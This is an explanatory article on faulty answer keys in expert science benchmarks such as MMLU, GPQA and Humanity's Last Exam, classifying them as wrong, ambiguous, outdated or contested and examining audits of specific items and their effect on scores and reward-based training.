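# Wrong and disputed answer keys in expert-level science benchmarks

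## How a benchmark question gets its answer key

Researchers measure what an AI model knows about science largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a stored answer to each and a rule for deciding whether a model's response matches. The best-known science benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, many at university level or above, and developers quote their scores when they release a new model. Auditors who rechecked the stored answers have found that some are wrong, some depend on how one reads the question, and some are disputed by specialists. These faults distort the scores, and they may also matter for training, because developers use the same kind of stored answers to reward models as they learn.

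### Items, keys and graders

An item is a benchmark question together with its stored answer, called the answer key (or key), and its written solution, if it has one. Each item has a single key, and in most benchmarks only the final answer of a response counts towards the mark.

Questions are either multiple choice or short answer. In multiple choice, the model picks from listed options, and the key is a letter. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical example about bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The options are four descriptions, and the key is B, "a red-brown volatile liquid". In short answer, the model has to produce a number, name or formula itself, and the key is the correct one.

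A grader is whatever compares the response with the key. The simplest kind is a string match, in which a program extracts the final answer and checks whether it has the same characters as the key. This works well for letters but badly for free text, where the same answer can be written in different ways. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) therefore uses string match for multiple-choice questions and a second language model for open ones, which can treat "NYC" and "New York City" as the same answer.

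### Three benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the oldest of the three benchmarks that matter most here. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented its 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, so most of the answers come from exam writers who had no part in the benchmark.

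A group based at New York University released GPQA in 2023. The benchmark's main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards doctorates in those fields wrote the questions and answers, and other experts checked them by trying to answer the questions. Developers mostly report scores on "diamond", a more strictly selected subset of 198 questions.

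The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions, about a quarter of them multiple choice and the rest requiring a short exact answer. They came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, who had to submit questions that leading models of the day got wrong. *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

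### From author to leaderboard

Suppose a doctoral student in chemistry writes a question for a new benchmark: "How many stereoisomers does 2,3-dichlorobutane have?" Stereoisomers are molecules with the same atoms and bonds but different arrangements in space. Two of this molecule's carbon atoms can each take two arrangements, so a common rule of thumb gives 2 × 2 = 4. The right answer is 3, because two of the four combinations are the same molecule.

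An error can first enter this item through its source. If the student copies it from lecture notes that apply the rule of thumb without its exception, the key will be 4 even if no one makes a new mistake. A benchmark like MMLU, which students assembled from existing exams, inherits any errors in those exams.

The author can add errors too. The student might start from a sound textbook and miscount the stereoisomers, or might write only "dichlorobutane", a name that covers several compounds with different numbers of stereoisomers. HLE requires a detailed written solution with every question, so a reviewer can at least see the author's reasoning.

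Reviewers catch more errors when they spend longer on a question. Phan and colleagues did not expect HLE's reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, and reviewers concentrated on whether the question met the guidelines. Five minutes is plenty for the dichlorobutane item, though a reviewer who uses the same rule of thumb will approve 4 as the answer. If a question rests on two pages of derivation or an unpublished experiment, a reviewer can check little more than the wording in that time. The organisers recognised this, and after release they invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full.

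Even if the student and reviewer both get the dichlorobutane question right, with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the key B, an error can enter when someone copies the item into the benchmark's data file. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found MMLU items whose key is B in the original source but C in the benchmark. The same mistake would change the dichlorobutane answer from 3 back to 4. They also found multi-line questions where part of the question had become option A and the original option D was missing. In other cases, they suggest, whoever reduced five options to four may have removed the correct one.

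The last step is grading. If the correct key for the short-answer version of the item is "3" and a response ends "three, counting one mirror-image pair and one meso form", a naive string match rejects it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based graders for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but recognise only 86 to 93 per cent of right ones on average. On general science questions, they recognise only 35 to 58 per cent. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that, of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash judged correct, a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2 per cent, while a grader model that the researchers had trained for the job accepted 78.7 per cent. Some of the rejected answers could in fact be wrong, since only Gemini had judged them correct.

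When model graders err, they are usually too lenient. In one test on competition mathematics that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model produced 33.6 per cent false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2 per cent false negatives (right answers rejected). Some model graders have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

These are errors in applying the key. Even a perfect grader cannot fix an error in the key itself. HLE's grader is OpenAI's o3-mini, which Phan and colleagues instruct to decide only whether a response matches the key, without attempting the problem or arguing for a different answer. If the key is 4 and a response correctly derives 3, the grader should answer "no". The rule is sensible, because otherwise every score would depend on how much chemistry the grader knew, but it means that no later step catches a wrong key.

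The score is the percentage of items on which the model's response matched the key. In a benchmark of 2,500 items, one item changes the score by 0.04 percentage points. Leaderboard readers see only the overall percentage, so they can't tell which failures were the model's and which came from errors in the key.

### The key as a reward

The same comparison can train a model as well as test it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this. The model in training writes one or more responses to a question. A grader checks each against the key, or against some other automatic test such as running the model's code, and returns a reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model so that responses like the rewarded ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands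 of questions. The reward is usually binary: 1 for matching the key and 0 for anything else. "Anything else" covers a wrong answer, "I don't know", and "the evidence does not settle this". (The Tulu 3 team paid 10 for a match instead of 1, which changes the scale and not the principle.)

A widely used algorithm called GRPO shows how the arithmetic works. It takes a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an "advantage", roughly

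advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers the dichlorobutane question eight times, and two of the answers match the key. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each matching response gets about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The formula does not depend on whether the key is true. If the key is 4, training makes the two responses with the answer 4 more likely and the six with the answer 3 less likely. If no response has the answer 4, all eight rewards are equal and the question has no effect on that round of training.

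Developers train models on science questions this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 22,000 multiple-choice questions among its reinforcement learning data, nearly half of them in chemistry and almost a third in biology. Each question has four to eight options, and the model receives a binary reward based on whether its choice matches the reference answer. The data also include 26,000 mathematics questions, on which the model scores 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

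These training questions should not include the benchmark's own test items, because a model's score on questions it has trained on is not a useful measure of its ability. A wrong key in MMLU or HLE therefore normally lowers a model's score without affecting its training. The worry about training concerns other collections of questions, and audits of benchmarks are relevant to it only to the extent that those collections were made in a similar way. There is some reason to think they were, since DeepSeek took the science questions for a later, supervised stage of training from public textbooks and online repositories, which is close to how the students assembled MMLU.

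### Calibration

Besides accuracy, a benchmark can measure a model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often the grader marks it right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90 per cent confidence on 50 of them and 60 per cent on the other 50. It is well calibrated if the grader marks 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right. If the grader instead marks 35 and 20 right, the model's accuracy is 70 and 40 per cent, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points in both groups.

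HLE asks each model for a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent and reports a calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy. When the benchmark came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7 per cent of the questions right with a calibration error of 89 per cent. The grader records a confidence of 100 when a response states none, which tends to raise the error.

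Good calibration means only that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model has zero calibration error if it always gives 0 per cent confidence and is always wrong, but the largest possible error if it gives the same confidence and is always right.

Wrong answer keys also distort measurements of calibration. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence on each of 100 items and answers 90 correctly, but ten of the keys are wrong. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly, it answers nine of those ten items correctly, and the grader marks all nine wrong. The model then scores 81 or 82, depending on whether its one mistake among the ten matches the wrong key, and looks overconfident by eight or nine points even though its confidence was exactly right.

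### What a single key assumes

A single key per question still has practical advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because free-form writing is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric, whereas anyone can count the letters that match a key. Grading costs almost nothing, needs no expert once the question is written, and applies the same standard to every model. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the results of 4,272 models on 13,232 MMLU questions. If every model answered every question, that is about 56 million answers, far too many for a panel of scientists to grade by hand.

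An answer key assumes that exactly one answer is correct and that whoever supplied the key knew which. In science, the first assumption is often accepted without argument. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, justifies using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on the grounds that questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics "usually have unique and verifiable answers". The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter, holding that RLVR applies only where someone can objectively verify the output.

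The grading rules leave little room for a model to express uncertainty. Under MMLU's original procedure, researchers count whichever option (A, B, C or D) the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model writes no response, so it cannot decline. Kalai and colleagues' review of influential benchmarks found that GPQA has no "I don't know" option, and HLE gives no credit for saying it.

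Developers filter their training questions mostly for ease of checking. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The Seed1.5-VL team removed questions whose keys were complex phrases, and stripped the options from multiple-choice questions so that the model could not score by guessing. Filters like these remove keys that are hard for a program to compare with a response. The dichlorobutane item would pass with either key, since a program can check for a 4 as easily as a 3.

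## Wrong, ambiguous, outdated and contested: four ways a key can fail

When a specialist rejects an answer key, the right remedy depends on what is wrong with it. A key that misstates the chemistry can be corrected. If the question has two readings, a new key would just be wrong under the other reading. If researchers have not yet found the answer, any key could turn out to be wrong.

### Definitions and tests

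| Fault | Definition | What would end the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key misstates something that the available evidence settles | A better reading of existing evidence |
| Ambiguous item | The wording or options allow more than one correct answer, or none | Rewording the question or its options |
| Outdated key | The key matched the best evidence when its author wrote it and no longer does | Adding the date of writing to the question |
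| Contested question | The wording is clear, and informed experts disagree because the evidence does not settle the matter | Only new evidence |

An item with any of these faults is unsound. The dichlorobutane question from the previous section can have either of two, depending on its wording. If it gives the compound's full name and the key is 4, the key is wrong, which can be shown with pencil and paper. If it says only "dichlorobutane", the item is ambiguous, and more chemistry can't settle the answer until the question's author names the compound.

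The answer key to "How many moons does Saturn have?" can become outdated. An author who wrote 82 in 2020 was right, but astronomers had confirmed 274 by March 2025. Adding "as of 2020" to the question makes the old key correct again, but no date would make the dichlorobutane key of 4 correct.

One example of a contested question is whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first from all other animals. The wording is clear and one of the two answers is presumably true, but genetic comparisons have supported both, depending on the data and the statistical model. A key of "sponges" may turn out to be right, but it is still faulty because its author could not have known that.

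Checking the wording first makes sense, because two people who read a question differently will seem to disagree about the facts. Once the wording is clear, an auditor can compare the key with the evidence its author had and then with today's evidence. If both contradict it, the key is wrong. If the older evidence supported it but today's evidence contradicts it, the key is outdated. If today's evidence does not settle the question, the question is contested. Deciding whether a question is settled takes some judgement, but roughly, it is settled if an informed person would want new data before reopening it.

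FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the research literature, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and reported that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. It gave the three items below as examples. Auditors can also make mistakes, so each item needs checking against sources written by neither FutureHouse nor HLE's question writers.

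### The rarest noble gas

The first item asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The key is oganesson, element 118, which sits below radon in the noble gas column of the periodic table. Researchers at Dubna in Russia first made it in 2002, and its half-life is about 0.7 milliseconds. The author presumably reasoned that an element known from an atom or two in a laboratory must be rarer than any gas in nature.

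FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only five atoms of oganesson and have measured none of its properties. Calculations predict that it would be a solid, and some chemists think it is too reactive to count as a noble gas. FutureHouse also pointed to published figures for the noble gases on Earth, including some from 2002, that leave out oganesson.

The point about solidity is weaker than it looks. *Oganesson: A Noble Gas Element That Is Neither Noble Nor a Gas* (Smits, Mewes and colleagues, 2020), which FutureHouse cites for it, evidently uses "noble gas" as the name of a group, whatever properties its members have. The objection about terrestrial matter is stronger. With a half-life of 0.7 milliseconds, an atom made in 2002 would almost certainly have decayed within a hundredth of a second, so for practically the whole year there was no oganesson on Earth. The key is right only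 if an absent element counts as the rarest. If "rarest" means the least abundant of the gases present, the answer is radon.

The item is ambiguous, because rewording it would settle the dispute without any new reading or measurement. The answer to "Which naturally occurring noble gas is least abundant on Earth?" is radon, while the answer to "Which element in the noble gas group did researchers first make in 2002?" is oganesson. FutureHouse was right to reject the item, although it fits poorly under the audit's description of answers that conflict with the literature.

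### The opened ampule

The second item asks for the "BUD" of a single-dose ampule in sterile surroundings after someone punctures it. BUD stands for beyond-use date, the time after which a pharmacist must discard a product. The keyed answer is one hour. In the rationale, the author accepts that using an ampule immediately is best practice, but maintains that Chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the American standard for preparing sterile drugs, allows an hour from puncture or opening.

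FutureHouse could not confirm this. It read the one-hour limit in sterile environments as applying to single-dose vials, not ampules, and concluded that the correct answer is to use the ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed.

The chapter, *Pharmaceutical Compounding—Sterile Preparations*, supports FutureHouse's conclusion. The version that became official in May 2024 states that "Opened single-dose ampules must not be stored for any time period." The reason is that the user opens a glass ampule by snapping off its neck and cannot reseal it, whereas a vial has a rubber stopper that closes again after a needle goes through it.

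The key is wrong rather than outdated, since there is no sign in older rules that it was ever correct. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Utilization of single-dose and multiple-dose containers* (2007) forbids storing opened ampules for any length of time, whatever the air quality. The California Code of Regulations' *Single-Dose and Multi-Dose Containers; Limitations on Use* likewise allows ampules for immediate use only.

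FutureHouse made a smaller mistake of its own about where the one-hour limit applies. In both state codes, it covers containers opened in air that is *worse* than ISO Class 5, a cleanroom standard that permits at most 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre. For a vial that stays in ISO Class 5 air, the Iowa Administrative Code allows six hours, and the 2024 version of Chapter 797 allows twelve. (An item about vials with a key of "six hours" would therefore be a good example of an outdated key.)

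The HLE key's one-hour answer may come from misreading guidance like the training material hosted by the Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center (TTUHSC). That material gives a one-hour limit for "single-use containers (e.g., bags, bottles, vials, etc.)", but the next sentence says that opened ampules should not be stored at all. A reader who stopped after the first sentence, or took "etc." to include ampules, would arrive at one hour. FutureHouse suggests that the confusion came from a slide from a California pharmacy board meeting, but both explanations are guesses.

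The item is also poorly worded. Ampules are not punctured, and the 2024 chapter uses "beyond-use date" only for preparations that a pharmacist has compounded, not for manufactured containers. The key would still be wrong if the item clearly asked how long a pharmacist may keep an opened single-dose ampule, because the pharmacist may not keep it for any length of time.

### What snakeflies eat

Snakeflies (order Raphidioptera) are slender predatory insects with a long, neck-like front section. The third item asks which foods people have recorded adult snakeflies eating. The options are nectar, fungus, three foods from New Zealand (māhoe pollen, karamū leaf tissue and totara aphids) and two combinations, one of which is nectar with totara aphids. The key is nectar alone. According to the author's rationale, several papers record snakeflies feeding on nectar, and the New Zealand options must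 be false because no snakefly has ever been found there.

FutureHouse found no good source for the claim that snakeflies feed on nectar. It cited a study in which researchers found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar, in the stomachs of dead snakeflies and related insects. It also cited a review that reports nectar feeding in some related insects but not in snakeflies. It concluded that a specialist would find the key widely contradicted.

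The auditors have the weaker case on this item. *Snakeflies (Raphidioptera) of British Columbia* (Cannings and Scudder, 2007) describes adults as active hunters of small insects and adds that they "are also reported to take nectar". That is close to the wording of the question, which asks only what people have recorded. A single credible record of nectar feeding would make the key correct, however many records there are of aphids and pollen. Stomach contents are also poor evidence of whether snakeflies drink nectar, because a liquid leaves no solid remains.

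Other specialists don't mention nectar, though they are tentative about diet in general. In *Raphidioptera*, a German-language overview, Aspöck and Aspöck (2009) write that adults of the larger of the two snakefly families are presumably all predators that prefer aphids. They suggest that adults of the smaller family, if they eat at all, may eat only pollen and perhaps plant juices. The Royal Entomological Society's *Snakeflies* and the encyclopedia entry *Raphidioptera (Snakeflies)* mention pollen as well as prey.

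None of these accounts gives an observer, place and date for nectar feeding. Such observations exist for prey. Tilden, in *A Note on the Manner of Feeding of Agulla adnixa Hagen*, put an adult female in a vial with a twig carrying 57 aphids and watched her eat them all in under nine minutes. Cannings and Scudder may have relied on an equally direct observation of nectar feeding or repeated an older handbook.

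The author's rationale also contains an error that FutureHouse did not mention when discussing this item. UC Riverside's *Neuroptera, Raphidiidae (Burmeister 1835)* reports that people brought a snakefly species from southern California to New Zealand in 1890 to eat the eggs of an insect pest, with limited success. The species did not become established. Snakeflies have therefore been in New Zealand, so the author's argument does not rule out totara aphids as prey, and a snakefly would probably eat them if it met them. The only reason left to reject the option is that nobody seems to have recorded a snakefly eating a totara aphid.

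This dispute is about what is already on record, so a search of old journals could settle it. If the item is faulty, it is because the key is wrong. On present evidence the key is probably right, though part of the reasoning behind it is wrong, and FutureHouse has not shown that the item is unsound.

### An ulcer exam from 1980

All three disputes are about evidence that someone could look up. The harder case is a key that nearly every expert of its day would have approved. A medical exam from about 1980 might have asked "What is the main cause of duodenal ulcers?", with excess stomach acid and bacterial infection among the options and excess acid as the key.

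Doctors had good reasons for that answer. Ulcers were rare in people who produced no acid. Operations that reduced acid helped, and cimetidine, an acid-suppressing drug introduced in the 1970s, healed most ulcers within weeks. But the acid theory did not explain why many patients produced normal amounts of acid, or why ulcers usually came back after patients stopped taking the drug.

There was little evidence that infection caused ulcers. Pathologists had occasionally reported spiral bacteria in the stomach since the nineteenth century, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for them in more than 1,000 biopsies and found none. Many doctors took the earlier sightings for contamination. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, had been treating ulcer patients with antibiotics since the late 1950s, but no controlled trial had shown that they worked.

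A well-informed dissenter in 1980 might reasonably have put 70 per cent on acid, 10 per cent on infection and 20 per cent on something not on the list, so they should not have answered "bacteria" with any confidence. In their own words, they could have written, "Acid is needed for the damage, but nobody has explained why these patients get ulcers and others with the same acid do not." That would have been the best answer on the paper, but a grader who followed the key strictly would have given it no mark. To get the mark, the dissenter had to choose acid, and the grader could not then have told them apart from a candidate who had never doubted it. Anyone who chose infection would have scored zero, whether they had guessed or had read everything available.

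Barry Marshall and Robin Warren took stomach biopsies from 100 patients in Perth, Australia, and reported in 1984 that 58 had curved bacteria, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. The species is now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84 per cent of patients who were still infected after treatment and in 21 per cent of those whose infection had cleared. By 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health was recommending antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

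The exam key is now outdated. For some years after 1984 the question was contested. In 1980 the key fitted none of the four definitions neatly, because the evidence did not settle the cause but hardly any experts disagreed about it. A panel of gastroenterologists reviewing the item would have approved it. Asking what the evidence had ruled out would have been more useful than counting their votes, because much of the case against bacteria rested on a single large negative study.

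### A reversal in heart medicine

Doctors call it medical reversal when a better study shows that an established practice does not work or does harm. One of the clearest cases involves drugs given after heart attacks. Survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent deaths.

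The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption. The investigators first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

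An exam key from 1985 that recommended such a drug would be outdated today. It was arguably never sound, because before the trial doctors had good evidence that the drugs reduced extra beats but only inferred that they saved lives. Whether to call it outdated or premature depends on how much evidence an author needs before writing a key.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40 per cent) contradicted the practice and 138 supported it. Researchers tend to run trials of practices they already have some reason to doubt, so this figure can't be applied to medical practice as a whole. The reversals still show that agreement among practitioners, even when it has lasted for years, is a poor substitute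 for a trial.

### Boundary cases

Some items are hard to classify because the answer depends on a convention. When a gas expands and pushes a piston, chemists usually call the work negative, because they count work done on the gas. Many engineers call it positive, because they count work done by the gas. A reviewer from the other discipline would reject the key, even though chemists and engineers agree about what happens to the piston. Such items are ambiguous, and stating the convention in the question fixes them.

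Conventions also change by decision. A key that gives nine as the number of planets in the solar system became outdated in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. The rule on ampules is similar, because only a revision of the standard, not a laboratory result, could make "one hour" correct.

Questions that ask for the "most plausible" or "best supported" option are about the state of the evidence as well as the world. If the 1980 exam had asked which cause of ulcers the evidence best supported, acid would have been a fair key, and it would still be correct for that date. Medical exams routinely ask for the most likely diagnosis, which can be the right answer even if the patient turns out to have something rarer. A question writer can often repair a contested question by rewording it this way, provided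 experts agree on which answer is best supported. But the best of four options can still be improbable, so a student who learns the key without the words "most plausible" has learned something stronger than the evidence supports.

Contested questions are hardest to identify when only a small minority dissents. Almost every subject has some dissenters, so treating any objection as proof of a contested question would leave few usable keys. The number of dissenters is also a poor guide. A question is contested when informed dissenters can point to evidence that the majority has not answered. Marshall and Warren were only two people in 1984, but they had a finding that other laboratories could check and that the accepted theory did not explain. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg also had little company when he argued from 1987 onwards that HIV does not cause AIDS. The evidence against him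 included people who developed AIDS after receiving infected blood and, later, patients kept alive by drugs that act against the virus.

When only a minority of specialists reject a key, a small panel of reviewers will often include none of them. If the minority is 10 per cent, three reviewers chosen at random will all accept the key about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### When agreement is good evidence

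Most people, including most benchmark reviewers, have to rely on expert agreement for most of what they believe about science. How reliable that agreement is depends largely on whether the experts could have made the same mistake together. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at the start, and each expert is right 80 per cent of the time. If five experts reach the same answer independently, the odds in its favour are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1. If all five took it from one textbook that is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as with one expert.

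Real cases fall between the two. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) that agreement is a sign of knowledge when it appears to rest on several kinds of evidence and the people who agree have varied backgrounds, share standards of evidence, and mean the same thing by the claim. The last condition matters for answer keys because reviewers can accept the same letter while reading the question differently.

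Shared sources are a particular risk for benchmarks. A reviewer who checks a key against the textbook its author used will usually agree with it, but this mainly confirms that the author copied correctly. The snakefly literature has the same weakness if the handbooks that mention nectar all rely on one report. Copying does no harm in the ampule item, because the item is about what the standard requires, and a faithful copy of the standard is good evidence of that.

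Experts can also have strong grounds for one part of a shared belief and weak grounds for another. In 1980, studies of acid secretion, surgery and drug treatment all supported the claim that acid plays a part in ulcers, which is still accepted. The belief that bacteria play no part had much weaker support, chiefly Palmer's biopsies and a general assumption that nothing could live in so much acid. The exam key combined the two claims, so a gastroenterologist who approved it endorsed both.

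## Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU consists largely of exam and textbook questions that students copied from the internet. Exam writers mostly ask about what they regard as settled, so copying errors should explain more of MMLU's faults than open scientific disputes do. In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained and the blogger Daniel Erenrich published examples of errors in MMLU. Gema and colleagues followed with a systematic audit called MMLU-Redux.

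The first version of the audit, from June 2024, covered 3,000 questions in 30 subjects. The final version, presented at the NAACL conference in April 2025, covers 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The questions come from MMLU's test set, the 14,042 questions that count towards a model's score.

### How the annotators worked

Fourteen of the paper's sixteen authors checked the questions. For each question, the annotator checked in order whether the question was clear and complete, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option was the key. The first failed check decided the category, so each question has at most one recorded fault. A badly worded question that also has a wrong key counts only as badly worded, so the audit may undercount wrong keys.

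Annotators searched the web for the exact question and its options. If they found it in a credible source, they compared the source's answer with MMLU's and decided for themselves which was right. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Annotators who were still unsure could label the question "expert", meaning it needed more expertise. The published breakdown has no column for this label, and the other columns add up to 100 in every subject, so it is unclear how many questions received it or what happened to them.

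### The 6.49 per cent estimate

The annotators found faults in 338 of the 5,700 questions, or 5.9 per cent. Because some subjects are much larger than others, Gema and colleagues weighted each subject by its size, which gives an estimate of 6.49 per cent for the whole test set, or about 912 questions. (Their text also contains a figure of "more than 9%", left over from the version with 30 subjects.)

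| Annotators' finding | Estimated share of MMLU | Virology, of 100 questions | Fault as defined earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 | Ambiguous, sometimes outdated |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 | Ambiguous |
| No correct answer | 0.62% | 4 | Ambiguous, sometimes outdated |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | 4 | Ambiguous |
| Wrong answer marked | 1.42% | 33 | Wrong key, sometimes outdated |
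| Total | 6.49% | 57 | |

Professional Law contributes about 276 of the 912 faulty questions, since it has 1,534 questions and the annotators faulted 18 of the 100 they checked. With a sample that small, the true number for law could easily be 100 higher or lower. Sampling error for MMLU as a whole is about one percentage point either way, and most of it comes from law.

Across the 15 subjects in natural science and medicine, the weighted rate is 6.6 per cent, almost the same as for MMLU as a whole. It falls to 3.4 per cent without Virology, and to 2.6 per cent if College Chemistry is also excluded. The annotators found no faults in their samples from Medical Genetics and College Physics.

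### Virology

Virology makes up just over 1 per cent of the test set but has more than a quarter of its estimated wrong keys. Many of them are on easy questions. One is about what to call a virus, such as influenza, that emerges suddenly and spreads around the world. The options are "epidemic", "endemic", "pandemic" and "zoonotic", and the key is "endemic", which describes a disease constantly present in a population.

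Stanford University's NLP research group hosts a file of Virology questions with MMLU's keys, and several other keys in it are plainly wrong. The key for which drug inhibits herpes viruses is azidothymidine, an HIV drug, although aciclovir, the standard herpes drug, is also an option. The key for the most recent revolution in hepatitis C treatment is interferon, which the direct-acting antivirals in another option replaced. The key for rotavirus is "RNA virus with RT" (reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that rotavirus does not have), although the options include its actual genome type, segmented double-stranded RNA.

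A virologist is unlikely to have written these keys. Most of the questions that Gema and colleagues traced came from the online student resources for a textbook, *Human Virology*, and they suspect that something went wrong when MMLU's compilers extracted the quizzes, though they did not find out what. A slip such as counting the options from zero instead of one would shift every key by the same amount, but the pandemic key is one place away from the right answer, the rotavirus key two and the hepatitis C key three. Uneven shifts like these could occur if the quiz page reshuffled its options each time it loaded and someone took the options from one loading and the letters from another, but this is a guess.

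An item on Ebola asks for the current best option for preventing future outbreaks. MMLU's key is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa, but the textbook's own quiz has a different answer. The other options are rebuilding health services, early diagnosis and developing vaccines. Even with the textbook's key, the item could become outdated because it asks for the "current" best option. Regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so the best option may have changed since the question was written.

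### What gets lost in copying

The most common fault in MMLU is an unclear question, not a wrong answer key. Often the question depends on material from its source that is missing from MMLU. Gema and colleagues found an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without including it, and a medical question without its photograph. Security Studies questions use abbreviations such as "HM" that earlier questions in the textbook had defined.

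In Logical Fallacies, 26 of 100 questions were faulty, and many of these contain no question. One consists only of an argument that Timothy must be inedible, because he is spoiled and spoiled things are inedible. The textbook-style exercise it came from began with an instruction to name the fallacy in each passage, but whoever copied the passages left out the instruction. Something similar happened in Business Ethics, where questions ask which statements in a list are correct but include only the last statement.

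Copying can also corrupt numbers. In Astronomy, 10¹⁶ became 1016 when the superscript was lost, and in Professional Psychology an option of 0.12 became 0.42. A College Chemistry question asks how many energy levels the manganese-55 nucleus has in a magnetic field. Its spin is 5/2, so it has 2 × 5/2 + 1 = 6 levels, but the options are 3, 5, 8 and 4. Someone may have removed the right option when cutting the list from five to four, as happened in other chemistry questions.

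Some errors were already in the source. Several wrong answers in Formal Logic come from Oxford Learning Link, a publisher's website, and the annotators ruled out copying errors as the cause. The key for one question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although both mean that F and L are true and C is false. Logical Fallacies includes a "solid slope" fallacy that the annotators could find only in a set of flashcards on the study site Quizlet.

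Taking questions from websites doesn't always introduce faults, though. The annotators found none in their samples of High School US History and High School Government and Politics, although answers to most or all of these questions appear on crackap, an exam practice site. These are practice questions for standardised exams, so each one probably makes sense on its own, unlike an exercise from a textbook chapter.

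### Scores and rankings without the faulty questions

Gema and colleagues took five error-prone MMLU subjects and removed the questions that had failed the audit, without correcting them. They then compared ten models' scores on the remaining questions with the models' published scores. In Virology, scores rose from 55–60 per cent to 86–93 per cent. In College Chemistry, they rose from 53–65 per cent to 64–76 per cent. In Professional Law, some scores rose and others fell.

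The models include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all released in 2023 or 2024. Newer models have long since replaced them, but these scores still show how much a bad set of keys can understate what a model knows. Anyone who saw only the original Virology scores would have thought that the best models of 2024 knew little about viruses.

The changes in ranking are less convincing. The paper's main example is the largest Llama 3.1 model, which moved from 16th to first in Virology, but those ranks come from different lists. The model was 16th on a public leaderboard of more than 50 models and first on a list of ten. Among those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 Virology questions passed the audit, and the ten models' scores correspond to between 37 and 40 correct answers.

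The paper's explanation of another example can't be right. In Human Sexuality, one version of GPT-4 fell from 91 to 43 per cent, which the paper attributes to removing faulty questions. A score of 91 per cent on the subject's 131 questions means about 12 wrong answers. Even if all 12 were among the 83 questions that passed, GPT-4 would have scored 86 per cent on those 83. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 37 to 94 per cent in the same subject, which removing questions couldn't have caused either. The two sets of scores presumably come from different responses. Perhaps the models refused to answer some questions about sex in one run but not in the other.

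The audit also found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in Professional Law and Formal Logic. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised MMLU's keys in training, since otherwise they should not match faulty keys. That reasoning holds when the key is wrong, but most of the faulty questions in these two subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic) have several correct answers. A model that picks one of the correct options will often match the key without having seen it.

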